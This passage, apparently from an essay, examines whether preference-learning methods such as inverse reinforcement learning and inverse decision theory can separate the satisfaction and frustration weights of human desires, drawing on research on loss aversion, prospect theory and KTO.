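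The other change, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. It can prevent an observer from inferring even the stake. If winning the local tournament could be worth more or less to Judith than winning the regional one, an observer would learn only how the average worth of entering one compares with that of entering the other. The observer can infer the stake from her choices only by assuming that a win is worth the same to her at both events, and that a loss is too.

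Economists met the same problem in their own models of choice over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and trace the problem to a single equation. In the notation used here it is

log(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (value of a − value of b)

Choice probabilities therefore determine only the differences between values. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model with 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Researchers can infer from trips like these how many extra miles drivers accept to avoid traffic, but not whether drivers are pleased to arrive on time or only upset to arrive late.

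A common remedy is to assume the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards can fit behaviour perfectly without being the true ones. In a study they mention, Anderson and colleagues infer what professional tennis players believe about their own serves by assuming a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The choice of numbers doesn't matter for that purpose, because rewards of 5/6 and −1/6 would predict the same serves as long as players don't discount over the few minutes a game takes. But it would matter if the rewards were read as measures of welfare, because the 0 would then mean that losing does a player no harm.

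Recent work has made the limit more precise but has not removed it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that some normalisation is needed to single out one reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the model of choice itself, so a better estimation method could not resolve it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets, including continuous ones.

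The most promising way to separate the two weights is to watch the same person in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different laws can fix the reward function up to a constant. But the split between Judith's two weights depends on that constant. If she wants to win in both environments, adding 4 to every reward changes none of her choices, so they don't reveal the split. The second environment would have to be one where her choices affect what she wants.

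In such an environment, reward functions that previously made the same predictions come apart. Each row of this table has a stake of 6.

| s | f | Value of raising the chance from 1/2 to 3/4 | Value of having the desire at a chance of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +1.5 | +3 |
| 5 | 1 | +1.5 | +2 |
| 3 | 3 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | −2 |
| 0 | 6 | +1.5 | −3 |

The third column is the same in every row, so we can't distinguish the rows by any choice about how to pursue the desire. The fourth column, which gives the value of having the desire at all, ranges from +3 to −3.

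Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the danger is general. Suppose a machine learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another whose laws differ even in a single state. Some of the reward functions that fitted the original behaviour can then be as far apart as their measure of distance allows. The same happens if the discount factor changes slightly. The result about changed laws concerns rewards that may depend on the next state, and both results describe the worst case. Rawat and Rust point to other work showing that some predictions about new conditions are safe. Predicting which of two new tournaments Judith will enter would be safe in this sense, since it requires only her stake and her chances.

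### Two senses of wanting

How much a machine misses by learning only the stake depends on what a desire is. Heathwood separates two senses of "desire" with a test he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone planning an afternoon with a friend might say, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do", and add that he wants to do what the friend wants. He isn't contradicting himself, because the first "want" refers to what he is disposed to choose and the second to what appeals to him.

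In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to act so that it happens or continues, and to be averse to something is to be disposed to act so that it stops or never starts. A person averse to a smell is disposed to make it stop, and that disposition is a desire for the smell's absence. The same is true of Heathwood's simple creature, which need only be disposed to get away from the smell. Attraction to an outcome is therefore the same as aversion to its absence, and Anne and Trevor have equally strong desires that do not differ in kind.

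In the experiential sense, wanting something means finding it appealing, and being averse to something means finding it unappealing. Anne and Trevor differ a great deal in this sense, because her desire is mostly aversion and his is mostly attraction.

Inverse reward learning measures desires in the behavioural sense. Heathwood notes that economists and decision theorists tend to use the word in this sense too, and they might reply that there is no split to find. Any ratio between the two weights would then come from their theory of welfare, not from anything the machine had observed. They could hold that satisfaction and frustration count equally, which would split a stake of 6 into 3 and 3, or that satisfaction counts five times as much, which would split it into 5 and 1. Heathwood himself thinks that the experiential sense is the one relevant to welfare. If he is right, and if Pallies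 is right that attraction and aversion account for the two weights, choices about how to pursue a desire don't reveal the difference that matters to welfare, which is how much of the desire is attraction and how much is aversion.

Besides observing choices, a machine could look for signs of feelings such as the joy, disappointment, dread and relief that Fanciullo describes. A player who looks relieved after winning has probably been dreading defeat. But these signs are sometimes missing. For example, Anne would give no sign on an ordinary morning of how she feels about ants.

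### Choices about what to want

A person sometimes chooses whether to have a desire, and then the frustration weight no longer cancels. Suppose several league teams invite Nora, who has never cared about winning, to join them. She knows that if she joins one, she will come to care whether it wins the league, and nothing else about joining matters to her.

Joining is then worth q(s + f) − f to her, and declining is worth 0. She should join a team if its chance of winning is above her break-even chance, q*, and decline if it is below. Since q* is f/(s + f) and 1 − q* is s/(s + f), dividing one by the other gives

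f/s = q* / (1 − q*)

If she joins teams with better than a 1 in 5 chance of winning and turns down the rest, q* is 1/5. Then f/s is (1/5)/(4/5), or 1/4, so satisfaction counts four times as much as frustration. Once she is on a team and cares about the league, an observer can learn her stake from what she does to help the team win. If the stake is 10, then f is q* × 10, or 2, and s is the remaining 8.

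A person who follows the Boltzmann rule becomes gradually more likely to accept as the chance rises past q*. With β at 1, Nora accepts 27% of invitations from teams with a 1 in 10 chance, 50% at 1 in 5, and 73% at 3 in 10. The learner looks for the chance at which she accepts half the time. If the teams charge for membership, a single price may be enough to find f. Suppose the most she would pay to join a team with an even chance is worth 3 on the welfare scale. Then f is the chance times the stake, minus that price, or 5 − 3, which is again 2.

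Choices to get rid of a desire work the same way. If a hypnotist offered to rid Judith of her wish to win, she would be better off accepting when her chance of winning was below 1/6 and refusing when it was above.

All this assumes that people forecast well. Nora has to know each team's chance of winning and how much she will mind losing once she cares, although she has never cared before. Suppose she believes every team is twice as likely to win as it really is. She then turns down teams whose true chance is below 1 in 5, because she thinks it is below 2 in 5. Her real ratio of f to s is (2/5)/(3/5), or 2/3, but an observer who assumed her forecasts were accurate would put it at 1/4.

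It also assumes that she considers only her own future welfare when she chooses. Let o be the combined weight of her other reasons for or against having the desire. She then joins when q(s + f) − f + o is greater than 0, so she switches at a chance of (f − o)/(s + f). If her weights are 8 and 2 but she has an objection worth −3, she switches at 1/2. An observer who left out the objection would conclude that her weights were 5 and 5.

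In some cases the mistake is much worse. Judith's desire to keep her friend has a break-even chance of 2/3. Suppose the friend is drifting away and her chance of keeping him has fallen to 1 in 10. She would be better off if she stopped caring, but she refuses because that would be disloyal. An observer who ignores loyalty will infer from her refusal that q* is at most 1/10 and f at most one ninth of s, and so wrongly conclude that losing him would hardly hurt her.

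Present desires can also oppose future ones. Suppose a vegetarian who lives next to a steakhouse is offered a pill that would give her a taste for steak. She could satisfy the taste every day, but she may still refuse the pill because she doesn't want to become someone who eats steak. The observer would have to conclude that her break-even chance is close to 1, and therefore, mistakenly, that going without steak would harm her enormously.

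### Inverse decision theory

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a problem with the same structure as Nora's. In *inverse decision theory*, an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and infers how that person weighs the two kinds of error. Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Records and test results give her a probability that each patient is having one.

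There are four possible outcomes, each with its own cost. Let A be how much worse it is to treat a patient who is not having a heart attack than to leave that patient alone, and let B be how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to treat it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the four costs affect the doctor's decisions only through one number:

c = A / (A + B)

The best rule for her is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she starts treating at 1 in 10, then c is 1/10 and B is nine times A.

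An observer who knows the probabilities can find c by looking for the point at which she switches. The number of decisions needed for an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

where p measures how often she meets cases close to her threshold. If the probabilities she faces are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and finding c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 74 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

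If every case is clear-cut, p is 0 near the threshold and no number of decisions is enough to learn the weights. Nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly reliable negative test, so an observer learns nothing from that decision about how people weigh public health against freedom. The observer learns more from the case of a traveller with symptoms and no test result, because people disagree about what to do. The weights are therefore easier to learn when the person choosing is uncertain.

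The method also works with some kinds of poor decision-making. A hurried doctor might consider only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows what she ignores, finding c takes about as many decisions as before. If the observer also has to work out what she ignores, it can still find c under some further conditions, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

The doctor wants sick patients to get treatment and healthy ones to be spared it. A and B each compare getting one of these things with a baseline of not getting it, so they are stakes, and c gives their ratio. The observer learns from c that she has nine times as much at stake in catching a heart attack as in avoiding needless treatment, but not whether she delights in catching heart attacks or dreads missing them.

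Laidlaw and Russell's result carries over directly to choices about desires, though they do not apply it there. Nora can make two kinds of mistake. She can take on a desire that ends in frustration, which leaves her worse off by f than if she had stayed indifferent, or she can pass up a desire that she would have satisfied and miss a gain of s. With f in place of A and s in place of B, c becomes f/(s + f), the break-even chance. The method then recovers the ratio of the two weights, though not the stake. It still requires uncertainty, because anyone seeking their own welfare would accept a desire that was certain to be satisfied and reject one that was certain to be frustrated, whatever the weights.

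The count of 74 is discouraging here because few people make that many choices about what to care about. A doctor may make 74 decisions in a week, but Nora would need around 74 invitations, all involving a desire with the same two weights. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people maximise expected utility. They leave prospect theory, a rival account of choice under risk that includes loss aversion, to future work.

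A machine could ask people questions instead of waiting for them to choose. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can determine the reward for every possible step, provided that they can include comparing a single step with an empty stretch in which nothing happens. The empty stretch provides the zero point that ordinary choices lack. Similarly, a machine might ask Judith to compare an afternoon of wanting to win and losing with an afternoon of not caring. Her answer would be direct evidence about f. But Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may find such comparisons hard to judge in the abstract, which biases the results, and Judith would have to imagine not caring about winning while she still cares about it.

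### Targets met by degrees

Choices reveal more about desires that can be partly satisfied. Suppose Judith wants to win ten matches this season and the observer knows it. Each win beyond ten makes her better off by u, and each win short of ten makes her worse off by d. She is indifferent between ten wins for certain and a coin toss between thirteen wins and nine. Since both outcomes of the toss are equally likely, the gain from three extra wins must equal the loss from falling one short, so d is 3u.

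This 3 is the ratio of two slopes, u and d, which measure how fast her welfare changes on either side of the target. The slopes don't show how reaching the target compares with never having had one, so we can't read the 3 as the ratio of f to s. Let k be how much better off she is with exactly ten wins than she would be without a target. Every outcome she might choose includes k, so it cancels, just as −f did for Anne and Trevor.

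If u is 1 and k is 0, nine wins leave her at −3, worse off than if she had never set a target. If k is 4 instead, nine wins leave her at +1, better off than without the target even though she missed it. Her choices between coin tosses are the same in both cases. Economists call a steeper slope on the losing side loss aversion, and it may reflect an error in how people choose as well as how much they care.

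### A common scale for before and after

Behaviour reveals the stake multiplied by β, but not the stake alone. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of choosing the better option depend on βΔ(s + f), so a stake of 6 with a β of 1 produces the same choices as a stake of 2 with a β of 3. Watching someone who never makes mistakes would not solve the problem, because Skalse and colleagues show that even a complete record of a person's preferences between gambles does not determine the scale of the reward function.

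A wrong β does little harm while a person's desires stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove that the learner still ranks all courses of action correctly, because the mistake only multiplies the whole reward function by a positive number. Under the Boltzmann model, it is also the only mistake about how people choose that leaves the ranking correct.

The scale starts to matter when a machine compares a person before and after a change in what she wants. Suppose Nora's choices during her first season fit a β(s + f) of 10, and a year later they fit 5. She may care half as much about the league, or she may care just as much but choose half as reliably. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version of the model, choices look random because people respond to things the observer cannot see. A new job that gave Nora other things to think about on match days could therefore lower β without changing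 her desire.

Money has the same weakness as a measure. If she would once have paid £100 to turn certain defeat into certain victory and would now pay £50, her stake may have halved, or she may be short of cash and value each pound twice as much. Another desire that seems unchanged can serve as a yardstick only if it really is unchanged. Suppose winning the league used to matter five times as much to her as her morning coffee and now matters two and a half times as much. Her stake in winning may have halved, or coffee may now matter twice as much to her.

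The break-even chance is a ratio, so it does not depend on the scale of the weights and cannot show whether a change has done Nora good. Suppose she began with an s of 8, an f of 2 and a β of 1, so that her desire was worth +3 at an even chance of winning. After a season with a persuasive coach, her break-even chance has dropped from 1/5 to 1/11, and her choices fit a β(s + f) of 8.8. If β is still 1, her weights are 8 and 0.8, and the desire is now worth +3.6 at an even chance. If β has risen to 4, her weights are 2 and 0.2, and the desire is worth only +0.9. Her choices fit both accounts equally well, so they cannot show whether she is better or worse off than before.

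## Loss aversion as evidence of the weights

Behavioural economists have spent decades measuring the *loss-aversion coefficient*, λ, which is how many times more a loss weighs in choice than a gain of the same size. Many people turn down an even chance of winning £100 or losing £60, as though losing a pound hurt more than winning one helped. λ looks like the ratio of f to s. If it equalled f/s, a machine could combine it with the stake to find both weights. For example, a λ of 2 and a stake of 6 would give an s of 2 and an f of 4.

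### Gains and losses in prospect theory

The coefficient comes from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992. On this theory, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a *reference point*, such as what they already have or what they expected to get. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the 1992 formula for the value v of an outcome z when the reference point is z₀:

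v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at least z₀

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

When the exponent α is less than 1, each extra pound won or lost matters a little less than the one before. The median values in the 1992 experiments were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ.

Suppose Judith can toss a fair coin to win G pounds or lose L pounds. Let α be 1, let her reference point be the money she has now, and suppose she weights each outcome by its true probability. The toss is then worth ½G − ½λL to her, so she accepts when G is greater than λL. With a λ of 2.25, she would risk £40 only for a chance of winning more than £90. If α were 0.88 instead of 1, she would need a possible win of just over £100.

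Prospect theory also allows for mistakes about probability, since people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. These mistakes don't affect the coin toss as long as Judith misjudges both sides equally.

The same amount of money can be a gain or a loss, depending on the reference point. Suppose Judith receives £60 from a tournament. If she expected nothing, the value is +60 on the simple version, where α is 1. If she expected £100, she is £40 short, and the value is −2.25 × 40, or −90.

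### How large the coefficient is

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. It found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. An earlier analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018), put λ at only 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles for money, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). The Healthcare Economist article also reports that Neumann and Böckenholt obtained 1.49 or 1.73, depending on their model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands.

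| Source | Evidence | λ | Win that balances an even chance of losing £40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Median in the 1992 experiments | 2.25 | £90.00 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates, 150 articles | 1.955 | £78.20 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 33 studies of brand choice | 1.49 or 1.73 | £59.60 or £69.20 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 17 studies of gambles for money | 1.31 | £52.40 |

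Brown and colleagues also recorded how each study was designed, but few design features had much to do with the size of the estimates. Their narrow interval is for the mean, so individuals could still differ widely. Chapman and colleagues reported in 2024 that about a quarter of the people in their college-age laboratory samples were gain-seeking, meaning that gains weighed more with them than losses. A machine that assumed the average λ would wrongly treat losses as weighing more for those people.

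Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion is a general trait. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins (2019) argues that much of the evidence has other explanations. For instance, people may keep what they own out of inertia rather than because giving it up would feel like a loss. Collins finds the evidence from risky bets better, but concludes that the effect typically appears when the stakes are material and turning the bet down does not simply preserve the status quo. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) reported loss aversion even with small amounts of money, but critics have replied that the methods of such studies favour that result.

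Walasek and Stewart found in 2015 that loss aversion partly depends on the range of gains and losses people are offered. This makes it hard to read λ as a fixed fact about a person's welfare, because losing £10 should not become worse for Judith when the experimenter changes the other bets on the list.

How people learn the odds may also matter. Busch and Pachur, in *Is there a description-experience gap in loss aversion?*, note that researchers have traditionally given participants a written summary of what each option might pay. A machine that observes Judith for an ordinary year would mostly see choices where she has learned the odds from experience, so estimates from written gambles may not apply to them.

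### An algorithm that learns loss aversion

Since people differ so much, it would be better to estimate Judith's own loss aversion from what she does. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, provide an algorithm for this. It starts from a model of how a loss-averse person learns, then looks for the degree of loss aversion that makes Judith's behaviour most likely.

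In the model, which develops ideas from *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013), a person keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each state. After acting, she compares the result with her estimate:

surprise = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (estimated value of this action)

An ordinary learner would move the estimate by a fixed fraction of the surprise. The loss-averse person first puts the surprise through a value function like the one in prospect theory, with a multiplier k₊ for good surprises and k₋ for bad ones. The function also has two exponents, ζ₊ and ζ₋, which correspond to α. If both exponents are 1, λ is k₋/k₊.

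Suppose Judith gives bad surprises double weight and keeps entering the local tournament, where a win is worth +5, a loss is worth −1 and each happens half the time. Her estimate of the tournament's value settles at 1, whereas an ordinary learner's would settle at the average, 2. At 1, a win is a good surprise of 4 and a loss is a bad surprise of 2, which she doubles to 4, so the two balance. For the regional tournament, with the same values but a win only a third of the time, her estimate settles at 0.2 instead of 1.

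The algorithm works backwards from her behaviour in five steps:

1. Guess values for k₊, k₋, ζ₊ and ζ₋.
2. Repeat the learning rule until the estimates stop changing, which gives the values that a person with those numbers would settle on.
3. Use the Boltzmann rule to turn these values into a probability for each action, and calculate the *loss*, a score that is lower when the guess makes the recorded actions more likely.
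4. Work out how the loss would respond to a small change in each number, and move all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it: new guess = old guess − step size × gradient.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop when the loss barely changes.

The fourth step is the hard one because changing k₋ changes the value of every action, and these values depend on one another. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the gradient satisfies a separate equation, which a computer can also solve by iteration. With exponents below 1, the value function's slope becomes infinite at the reference point, so they modify the function with a small constant that keeps the slope finite.

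They first tested the algorithm on simulated travellers crossing a grid. One final square was worth +1 and others were worth −1, while the squares along the way were worth +0.1 or −0.1. A traveller moved in the intended direction 93% of the time and otherwise slipped in another direction. The travellers ranged from one who sought risk for the sake of gains to others who weighed losses far more heavily than gains. Given 1,000 journeys by each traveller, the algorithm found value functions that reproduced each traveller's most likely route. They also reproduced the probabilities of individual moves with an average error below 0.05.

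People's real value functions are unlikely to have exactly the shape that a researcher assumes, so Ratliff and Mazumdar also tried fitting functions of the wrong shape. They recorded 10,000 journeys by a traveller with a prospect-theory value function. Functions of roughly the right shape gave an average error of 0.015, while a simple exponential function gave 0.054. In a further test, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of journeys, so halving it took about four times as much data.

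In the other example, passengers decided whether to take a ride now or wait for the price to fall. Ratliff and Mazumdar took travel times and prices from Uber data for a trip in Washington, D.C., at five in the morning. The price ranged from the normal fare to 2.2 times as much, and a passenger's satisfaction fell the longer she waited. Again the learned behaviour was very close to the original, with average errors of around 0.01. Passengers who were more loss-averse were more likely to take the ride at every price.

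Like the travellers, however, the passengers were simulated. The algorithm received the reference point and the reward for every outcome, so it only had to find the shape of the value function. With a real passenger, it would have to learn how much she minds waiting as well as how she treats losses.

### Loss aversion in language-model training

Developers of language models also use λ, but they choose it themselves. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their training method Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). It uses single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, whereas many other methods need people to compare two responses to the same prompt.

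KTO gives each response an implied reward, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model. The reference point is the average implied reward of the responses the model might now give. KTO subtracts the reference point from the response's implied reward and applies an S-shaped curve to the difference, in place of the curve from prospect theory. It also replaces λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones.

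Both weights are *hyperparameters*, settings that a developer fixes before training. A developer who had nine bad examples for every good one might raise λ_D to make up for the shortage, which would have nothing to do with how much anyone minds a bad answer. In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO performed as well as or better than methods that learn from comparisons. That is a good reason to use it, but it isn't evidence that the two weights match any person's.

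Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that two popular older methods imply a loss-averse value function, although nobody put λ into them. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate. The *MR-Align* formula requires only that the weights be positive, which keeps the loss from going below zero.

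### Two different zero points

Even a perfect measurement of Judith's λ would not give us f/s, because the two ratios have different zero points. A person's λ compares gains with losses relative to the status quo or to what she expected, while f/s is measured from the indifference baseline of not having the desire. Someone who gambles in an experiment wants money both before and after the coin lands, so the experiment includes no case in which the desire is absent.

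Suppose the reference point is what a person expects. With a chance q of satisfying a desire, she expects V = q(s + f) − f. The gain if she satisfies it is s − V and the loss if she doesn't is V + f, which work out as

gain = (1 − q)(s + f)

loss = q(s + f)

A person's gain or loss relative to what she expects depends only on her chance and her stake. If Anne has an even chance of avoiding the ants and Trevor has an even chance of being interviewed, each stands to gain 3 or lose 3 relative to what they expect. If both give losses double weight, λ is 2 for both of them, but f/s is 5 for Anne's desire and 1/5 for Trevor's.

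The status quo is no better as a reference point. On an ordinary morning Anne is free of ants, so her only possible change is a loss of the whole stake, 6. Trevor is not on television, so his only possible change is a gain of 6. Who faces the gain and who faces the loss depends on their current situations, and would be reversed if Anne were already covered in ants and Trevor were already on television.

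Ratliff and Mazumdar's algorithm has the same limit, because in their model adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to an option's value. Swapping Judith's two weights, 5 and 1, therefore lowers her estimates for the two tournaments by 4 each, from 1 and 0.2 to −3 and −3.8, so her choices stay the same. An observer could learn from her choices exactly how much extra weight she gives to bad surprises and still not know how much losing harms her compared with never having cared.

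To treat λ as f/s, one would have to assume that people judge the outcomes of a desire from the position of not having the desire, that satisfaction and frustration are the same size apart from λ, and that λ reflects a real difference in welfare. The break-even chance would then be λ/(1 + λ), which is between 57% and 69% for the estimates in the table. But if one λ applied to every desire, all desires would have the same ratio of f to s, and Pallies's examples of the ants and the interview are a strong argument against that. If λ varied between desires, the machine could learn nothing about the ants case from an average based on gambles for money.

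The assumption about the starting position is most plausible when someone is choosing whether to acquire a desire. Nora doesn't yet care about the league, so the status quo for her really is the indifference baseline. Loss aversion then gets in the way of measuring the weights. If she gives possible frustration λ times its proper weight, she joins a team when qs is greater than λ(1 − q)f, and the chance at which she switches, q*, satisfies

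q* / (1 − q*) = λ × f/s

If s is 8, f is 2 and λ is 2, she switches at 1/3 instead of 1/5. An observer who didn't know she was loss averse would conclude that frustration counts half as much as satisfaction, when it actually counts a quarter as much. An observer who corrected for loss aversion using the estimates in the table would put the ratio of f to s between 0.22 and 0.38.

All of this assumes that the extra weight is a mistake. If Nora doubles the weight of frustration because it will be twice as bad for her as the figure of 2 suggests, then f is 4, and the observer who made no correction was right.

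### Preference or error

The same doubt applies to gambles for money. Suppose a machine looks after Judith's savings and can take an even chance of gaining £100 or losing £60 for her. She would turn it down, because she gives losses double weight. If the double weight is an error, the machine benefits her by accepting, since the gamble is worth £20 on average. If losing £60 is as bad for her as winning £120 would be good, accepting is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 120, or −10.

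However much behaviour the machine observes, it cannot tell from this whether loss aversion reflects a person's weights or a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start by assuming that the observer knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person with a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is the rule, including all its errors and biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. A reward function and planner are *compatible* with the person if together they produce exactly what the person does.

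Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question.

That planner is absurd, but more ordinary ones are enough to cause trouble in the case of loss aversion. Here are three accounts of Judith's gambling, all with a reward of G for winning G pounds:

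| Reward for losing L pounds | What her planner does with losses | When she accepts an even gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −2L | Weighs them correctly | G greater than 2L |
| −L | Doubles them | G greater than 2L |
| −½L | Multiplies them by four | G greater than 2L |

On the first account, she is perfectly rational and losses hurt her twice as much as gains help her. On the second, she is biased, and losses and gains matter equally. On the third, she is so biased that she ought to care less about losses than about gains. We can infer only the product of her bias and the relative weight of losses from her behaviour, just as we can infer only λ × f/s from Nora's invitations.

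Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because the accounts agree in all of them. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike a change of scale, moving from the first account to the third changes which gambles are good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result of Everitt and colleagues to show that if nothing is known about the planner, then whatever the machine does, some compatible reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

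Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and find that the simplest accounts include three useless ones:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
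- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and the planner always takes the largest immediate penalty.

Each of these accounts needs little more than a description of Judith's behaviour, which any compatible account has to contain in some form. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account from its opposite. If Judith wants to win and is fairly good at getting what she wants, her behaviour also fits an account in which she wants to lose and is equally good at getting the opposite of what she wants. The second account is almost as simple as the first, because its program needs only two extra minus signs.

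The two ordinary explanations of her loss aversion are even closer in length. Each program has to double her losses once, in either the reward function or the planner, and where it does so hardly affects its length.

These results depend on the programming language used to measure length, because someone could always invent a language in which the true account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to languages that can express basic operations, such as a change of sign, in a few symbols. Simplicity still fails to identify the true account if it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

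They also argue, though they don't claim to prove it, that an account most people would find reasonable has to be complicated, because it must include how large each bias is and when it occurs. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those people would have to include that difference. Views about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and even in the same person from day to day.

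Yet people judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. A machine would need some too. If it assumed that a person's aversion to a loss is an error whenever she would disown it after seeing the odds written out, it might accept the £100 gamble for Judith. If it assumed instead that nobody is wrong about how much losing bothers them, it would not.

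Another possible way to learn what a person wants is to look at how they reach a decision. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want the money and think from the cards that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. She makes the same bet either way, but her reasoning differs, so someone who could read its steps could tell what she wants. If Alice is human, they would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

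### Learning the errors from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine can learn a planner from data under modest assumptions. They always assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the machine knows the person's true rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

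Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of person moving around small grids. Six chose without random noise. Of these, one planned perfectly, two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two were too confident or not confident enough about where their moves would take them. The other six planned in the same ways but chose by the Boltzmann rule. None was loss averse. A neural network learned to imitate the planner and then inferred the rewards. The result was scored by the share of the best possible reward a machine would collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

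| What the machine assumed or learned about the planner | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. As the last row shows, the network also needed the further assumption. Without it, the network could not distinguish someone who seeks rewards from someone who avoids them, and its inferences were almost worthless.

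The neural network also had the drawback of planning only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the perfect planners rose to 98.1%, from about 87% when the network learned the planner. But the exact method scored only 8.7% on people who followed the Boltzmann rule with no other bias. Shah and colleagues suggest a compromise that combines learning from data with what psychologists already know about human bias.

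Neither further assumption would settle whether Judith's loss aversion is an error. If the machine is to use known rewards, someone has to tell it what losing £60 is worth to her, and the value they enter determines the answer. If they enter −60, the machine will learn that her planner doubles losses, and if they enter −120, it will learn that her planner is unbiased. Assuming that she is close to optimal favours the account on which losses really hurt her twice as much, because that account makes her planning perfect. A machine that made this assumption would tend to put loss aversion into her reward function whether or not it belonged there.

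A person's errors can sometimes help an observer who knows about them to learn her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes two prizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids both, so the observer can't tell which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Likewise, an observer who already knew Judith's λ could correct for it and learn more from some of her gambles than from those of a more careful player. But it is difficult to find out her λ without first knowing what losses are worth to her.

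### What feelings could add

One way to separate preference from error is to ask people how gains and losses feel. This requires the normative assumption that reported feelings are evidence of how good or bad the outcomes are. Suppose Judith predicts before a match that winning will lift her mood by 3 points and losing will lower it by 6, and her choices give losses twice the weight of gains (λ = 2). If a win lifts her mood by 3 points but a defeat also lowers it by only 3, her loss aversion came from a mistaken forecast. The machine has less reason to overrule her if a defeat does lower her mood by 6, because her forecast was accurate.

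The result could depend on when she is asked. On the evening of the match, a defeat might hurt twice as much as a win pleases, but by the end of the week it might hurt no more than a win pleases. The machine would have to decide how much each of those moments counts.

Surveys can cover longer periods by following people's satisfaction with life as their incomes rise and fall. But if satisfaction drops further after a pay cut than it rises after an equal pay rise, this does not show that f is larger than s. Someone who loses a salary she wants to keep goes from a satisfied desire to a frustrated one, a drop of s + f, while someone who gets a higher salary she wants goes from a frustrated desire to a satisfied one, a rise of s + f. The survey therefore compares the stakes of two different desires, without showing how either stake is split between s and f.

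Finding f itself requires someone like Nora. A researcher could ask players before a tournament whether they care about winning, and afterwards compare how the losers who cared feel with how the losers who didn't care feel. The difference would estimate f. The same comparison among the winners would estimate s. But people who care about winning may differ from the others in temperament, and a player who is gloomier than Nora even on days without a match would make f look too large.

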